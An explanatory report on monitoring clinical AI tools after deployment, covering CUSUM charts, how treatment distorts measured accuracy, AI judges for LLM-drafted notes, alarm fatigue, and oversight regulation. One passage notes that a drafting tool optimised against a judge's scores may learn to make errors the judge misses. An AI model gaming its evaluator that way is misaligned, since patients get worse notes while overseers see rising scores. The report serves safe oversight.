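S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

*S_t* is the score after patient *t*, and it starts at zero. *x_t* is 1 if the tool missed the patient and 0 if it flagged them. The allowance, *k*, lies between the normal miss rate and the rate the hospital wants to detect. The chart raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, *h*.

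To detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40%, the invented hospital could set *k* at 0.25. Each missed patient then adds 0.75 to the score, and each flagged patient subtracts 0.25. While the tool works normally, the score falls by 0.05 per patient on average and keeps returning to zero. Once the miss rate reaches 40%, the score rises by 0.15 per patient on average. Because the score can't go below zero, a long period of good performance can't offset a later decline.

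The table shows a possible run of ten septic patients after the decline.

| Septic patient | Tool's result | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | +0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Flagged | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Flagged | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Missed | +0.75 | 1.00 |
| 6 | Missed | +0.75 | 1.75 |
| 7 | Flagged | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| 8 | Flagged | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 9 | Missed | +0.75 | 2.00 |
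| 10 | Flagged | −0.25 | 1.75 |

Four misses in ten septic patients are only weak evidence that the tool is failing. But if it kept missing 40% of septic patients, the score would reach 5 after about 22 more septic patients.

The threshold determines how quickly, on average, the chart detects a decline and how often it raises a false alarm. These averages assume that patients are independent of one another and that the score is zero when the decline begins.

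| Threshold | Septic patients between false alarms | Septic patients needed to detect the decline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 18 |
| 4 | 276 | 24 |
| 5 | 555 | 31 |

If the hospital has 100 septic patients a month, a threshold of 5 would detect the decline in about nine days, or 30 patients, and raise a false alarm about every five and a half months. The sample-size formula used earlier gave a similar number, 29 patients, but it applies to a single test. The chart runs continuously, so nobody has to guess when a decline began. It needs a reliable list of septic patients, including those the tool missed.

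Feng and colleagues demonstrated CUSUM charts in a simulation of a tool that predicts low blood pressure. One patient arrived at each step. At step 30, they changed the patients' average blood pressure and, more strongly, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. An alarm sounded at step 35. The five-patient delay depends on the size of the simulated change, so an alarm in a real hospital could take much longer. They charted the tool's inputs separately from its errors, which would help a hospital tell whether its patients had changed or the tool's predictions no longer fitted them.

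### When treatment changes the outcome

Even complete outcome data can be misleading, because clinicians act on alerts. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians treat 60 of the flagged patients, including 18 of those 30, and treatment prevents deterioration in nine of the 18. The other 21 patients deteriorate, so the tool's measured positive predictive value is 21%, although 30 of its flags were right.

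If clinicians lose trust in the tool and treat only 10% of flagged patients, an average of 28.5 deteriorate, and measured PPV rises from 21% to 28.5%. An analyst might conclude that the tool had improved, although it had not changed and more patients were coming to harm.

The general formula is:

observed PPV = p(1 − a·e)

*p* is the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate without treatment, *a* is the share of flagged patients whom clinicians treat because of the alert, and *e* is the share of deteriorations among treated patients that treatment prevents. The formula assumes that clinicians are no more likely to treat the patients who would deteriorate than the others. If they treated all 30 patients who would otherwise deteriorate, only 15 would deteriorate, and the tool would look even worse.

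A fall in clinicians' trust can also hide a real decline in the tool's performance. Suppose only 22 of every 100 flagged patients would now deteriorate without treatment, and clinicians respond by treating 10% of flagged patients instead of 60%. Observed PPV is then 0.22 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.5), or 20.9%, almost the same as before. A chart of PPV would stay nearly flat even though clinicians had noticed the problem and stopped acting on most alerts.

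Better treatment has the opposite effect. If it prevented 80% of deteriorations instead of 50%, observed PPV would fall from 21% to 15.6% with no change in the tool. Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective an AI tool is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade. The problem is smaller for tools that detect something already present, such as a fracture on an X-ray, because treatment doesn't change whether the fracture was there.

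Statistically, the best remedy is to withhold the tool's output from a random sample of patients. Their outcomes show how accurate the tool is when nobody acts on it. The hospital would need to withhold alerts for about 190 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in PPV from 30% to 22%. If it withheld one alert in 20, it would need 3,800 flagged patients, which would take more than ten months at 365 a month. With the working tool in this example, about 17 of the 190 would deteriorate because clinicians did not receive the alert. Feng and colleagues say the ethics of this approach need examination.

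A silent run avoids that problem if the tool is not yet in use, but once clinicians rely on a tool, running it silently means taking it away from them.

Analysts can instead try to estimate what would have happened without treatment. The simplest way is to look only at flagged patients whom clinicians did not treat. If clinicians left 40 of the 100 patients untreated at random, about 12 would deteriorate, giving the correct PPV of 30%. But clinicians tend to treat the sickest patients first, so perhaps only six of the 40 would deteriorate, and the estimate would be 15%. Statistical adjustment can correct for this if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, but they may not include a nurse's impression that a patient looks unwell.

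*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) presents a CUSUM method that tracks how well a model performs for patients with given characteristics, using alarm limits that change over time. The method works if the records account for clinicians' choices, or if the bias from unrecorded reasons stays constant. The second condition might not hold if clinicians began choosing patients differently, perhaps because they had lost trust in the tool. The researchers also used simulations to investigate how over-trust in a model may delay detection of a decline in its performance. They illustrated the method with a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, using data from the Covid-19 pandemic.

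The best method depends partly on what the hospital wants from monitoring. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) contrasts the aim of repeatedly measuring a model's accuracy with the aim of exposing as few patients as possible to a faulty model. A hospital that mainly wants to limit exposure might pause a tool on weaker evidence, especially if clinicians can manage well without it.

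### Charting disagreement with an automated judge

Notes and letters drafted by language models have no single correct version, so analysts can't score them as they would a sepsis prediction. Clinicians have to read them to judge their quality, and one vendor's system alone drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. It proposes that clinicians audit a sample of the judged cases and that hospitals use CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with the judge.

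The calculation is the same as for sepsis. If clinicians normally disagree with the judge on 10% of audited notes and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 20%, it could set *k* at 0.15. Each disagreement would add 0.85 to the score and each agreement subtract 0.15.

An alarm would not show what had gone wrong. The drafting tool might have begun to leave out instructions to seek emergency care, while the judge continued to pass its notes. The judge might have changed because its vendor updated the underlying model, or the patients might be different. To test the judge, staff could have it re-score a fixed set of notes that clinicians had already graded. If its scores differed from its earlier ones, the judge had changed. Clinicians would still need to review recent notes, because the fixed set can't show how well the judge scores notes about current patients.

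The total rate of disagreement can also hide a judge's failure to catch unsafe notes. In an example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90 notes out of 100. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge catches 90% of them. If only five are unsafe, it catches none. A hospital should therefore keep separate charts of the unsafe notes that the judge passes and the safe notes that it fails.

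Automated judges are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed. In another study, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Clinicians are an imperfect standard too, as three urologists who applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

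A judge also becomes less useful as a monitor if the hospital or vendor uses its scores to improve the drafting tool. The tool may learn to make errors the judge overlooks, so the scores rise while the notes stay the same or get worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians who are not involved in improving the tool test the revised version without seeing the judge's scores. They say the feasibility and benefits of their proposals still need testing. The disagreement chart would still depend on clinicians, but they would have time set aside to check a chosen sample, so it would not rely on someone happening to notice a problem.

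### False alarms for the monitoring team

A monitoring team can suffer alert fatigue too. Suppose a hospital has 30 AI tools with ten charts each, and every chart raises one false alarm a year. The team would get 300 false alarms, or about six a week, and investigating them at half a day each would take 150 working days. If three tools really got worse and each triggered one alarm, only 1% of alarms would be true, compared with 22% of the sepsis alerts nurses receive.

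A team in that position might start closing alarms after a quick look, or blame every unusual week on the season. There seems to be little research on how monitoring teams respond to false alarms, but the cry-wolf effect, overload and habituation could affect analysts as well as nurses.

The team could raise its thresholds, though the sepsis chart shows this delays detection. It could also keep fewer charts, or group alarms that probably share a cause, such as a server upgrade that affects ten charts on the same morning. IHI reports that many organisations are beginning to sort their tools by risk and monitor the riskiest most closely. A hospital could check whether its team still responds to alarms by occasionally introducing a known fault into a test copy of a tool.

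Many hospitals do not yet monitor their AI tools closely enough to have too many alarms. According to IHI, most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and no off-the-shelf software yet tracks performance and detects drift continuously. Most health systems also lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring. Feng and colleagues found very few studies that evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data, so the case for it rests largely on statistical reasoning and simulation.

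### Owners, pauses and update notices

An alarm is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) advises British departments to name one person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. IHI describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional joint owners of each tool. Three owners cover more of the problem than one, but each may wait for another to act, so the hospital still needs to decide who has the final say.

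That person should be able to pause the tool without waiting for a committee, and should know in advance when to do so. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement between an AI and radiologists about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits. The department reviews the affected cases and watches the tool more closely until it understands the cause. The college also mentions temporary suspension for serious declines. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list other responses, including returning to the previous version and restricting the tool's use.

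Restricting a tool's use may be safer than pausing it entirely. In a hypothetical case from the college, an AI that moves urgent head scans to the top of the radiologist's list does not work for children. A radiographer notices that a child's scan looks abnormal but assumes the AI will prioritise it, and the report comes hours late. The department then keeps the AI for adults and puts every child's head scan at the top of the list. Abou Mrad and colleagues make a related point about judges that block unsafe text. Disabling a faulty judge may remove a safeguard, so a hospital should check that its fallback works before doing so.

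The owner also needs to know when the software changes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of US-authorised devices in which 44.9% had received version updates. At that rate, a hospital with 20 radiology AI tools would have about nine that had changed at some point. An update can make an old baseline meaningless, so analysts who don't know about it may attribute its effects to a change in the patients, or average the two versions together and see nothing unusual.

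Since 1 October 2024, British regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays. The inventory must include the current version of the software and the year it was installed. The year alone is too vague to explain a jump on a weekly chart, so a hospital should record the exact date. The college also suggests asking suppliers how they announce updates and whether they revalidate a tool after an update or when a hospital changes its scanners.

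Feng and colleagues point out that a vendor can pool data from many hospitals but has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product, while a hospital can choose measures that suit its patients but sees only its own data. They expect the two to share responsibility, with hospitals making local adjustments and vendors developing larger updates. They also argue that an independent body should do the monitoring, and that regulators should be able to suspend a tool's licence if its performance declines substantially at many sites.

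### What the rules require

In the United States, the FDA mainly regulates manufacturers. Its 2025 guidance on predetermined change control plans covers updates that a manufacturer describes to the agency in advance. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the guidance calls for a justified standard of correctness and test data that developers have kept separate. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine, but does not say what evidence a change based on a judge's scores would need. Neither document gives hospitals a general duty to monitor their tools.

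Many hospital tools also fall outside device regulation. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), emergency-department risk scores are often locally developed and unregulated, and the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that recommended local monitoring. The guidance was not an accreditation standard.

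The European Union's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. *Beyond Automation* explains that Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, stay alert to automation bias, and override or interrupt them. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, says these people must have the authority and technical means to adapt a system or switch it off if necessary.

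Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to a year, so hospitals should check which date is now in force.

The EU's older Medical Device Regulation already applies, but it has no specific requirement for human oversight, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*. EU law makes the software provider responsible for surveillance after a device goes on sale. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the device and surveillance rules, compared with 10% of those who did not use them.

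Data-protection law may also apply. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which protects people from certain decisions based solely on automated processing. If a clinician routinely defers to the AI, their formal approval may not be enough to keep a decision out of this category. Routine deference would be hard to establish from approval records alone, because they don't show whether the clinician thought carefully before agreeing.

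### Why a clinician's presence is not oversight

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argued in 2026 that involving a clinician does not by itself make oversight meaningful. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises the four conditions they consider necessary: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene.

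A nurse who receives sepsis alerts may be able to oversee the tool's use for one patient, but not its overall performance. The nurse can read the reasons for a score, examine the patient and override the alert. But the nurse probably doesn't know the tool's current sensitivity, has no time to follow up hundreds of patients, and can't change the threshold or switch the tool off. A hospital that relies on the nurse to guard against drift is assigning a task the nurse doesn't have the means to do.

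*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a similar mismatch, in which clinicians are responsible for checking AI drafts but lack the knowledge, time or authority to do so fully. In its test case, the discharge of newborns from hospital, relevant knowledge was spread among bedside staff, families, other professionals and the records. Staff who raised a concern did not necessarily have any control over the final decision.

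W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan Law School similarly argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) divides governance among the hospitals that use the tools, central bodies such as the FDA, and individual clinicians, who now carry a large part of it.

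*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes dividing responsibility in a way that fits the evidence on what each party can see. Developers would validate updates and document a tool's limitations, hospitals would monitor it and respond to incidents, and clinicians would interpret its output for the patient in front of them. The review argues against placing all responsibility on endoscopists, who can't inspect the training data, modify updates or detect drift on their own. However, Sebin and Karaman Sebin say there is still limited evidence that governance processes reduce harm.

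### Keeping clinicians as a source of detection

Automated monitoring can also miss failures. If analysts take the baseline from a tool that has performed badly since its launch, bad performance will look normal. A fault in the record system can corrupt both the tool's inputs and the data used to check it. And if the hospital counts sepsis only when a clinician records it, the figures will omit patients whose sepsis both the tool and the clinicians missed.

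Clinicians can fill some of these gaps. They may recognise an absurd output from a single case, before a monitoring chart has enough data to trigger an alert, and they know about changes on the ward that nobody has recorded. The Royal College of Radiologists says that regular user surveys and feedback can reveal problems early, including some that formal audits miss. Patients also seem to want clinicians involved. In a survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of respondents considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary.

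How much clinicians add depends on whether they catch the same failures as the monitoring team. Suppose the team detects 70 of 100 failures and clinicians detect 30. If the two are independent, together they would detect 79. The total would stay at 70 if clinicians noticed only failures the team had already found, and would reach 100 if they noticed the 30 the team missed.

Analysts can use clinicians' reports to decide where to look. If nurses on a cancer ward say the sepsis tool has stopped sending alerts, an analyst can check that ward's septic patients the same day without waiting for the hospital-wide chart to reach its threshold.
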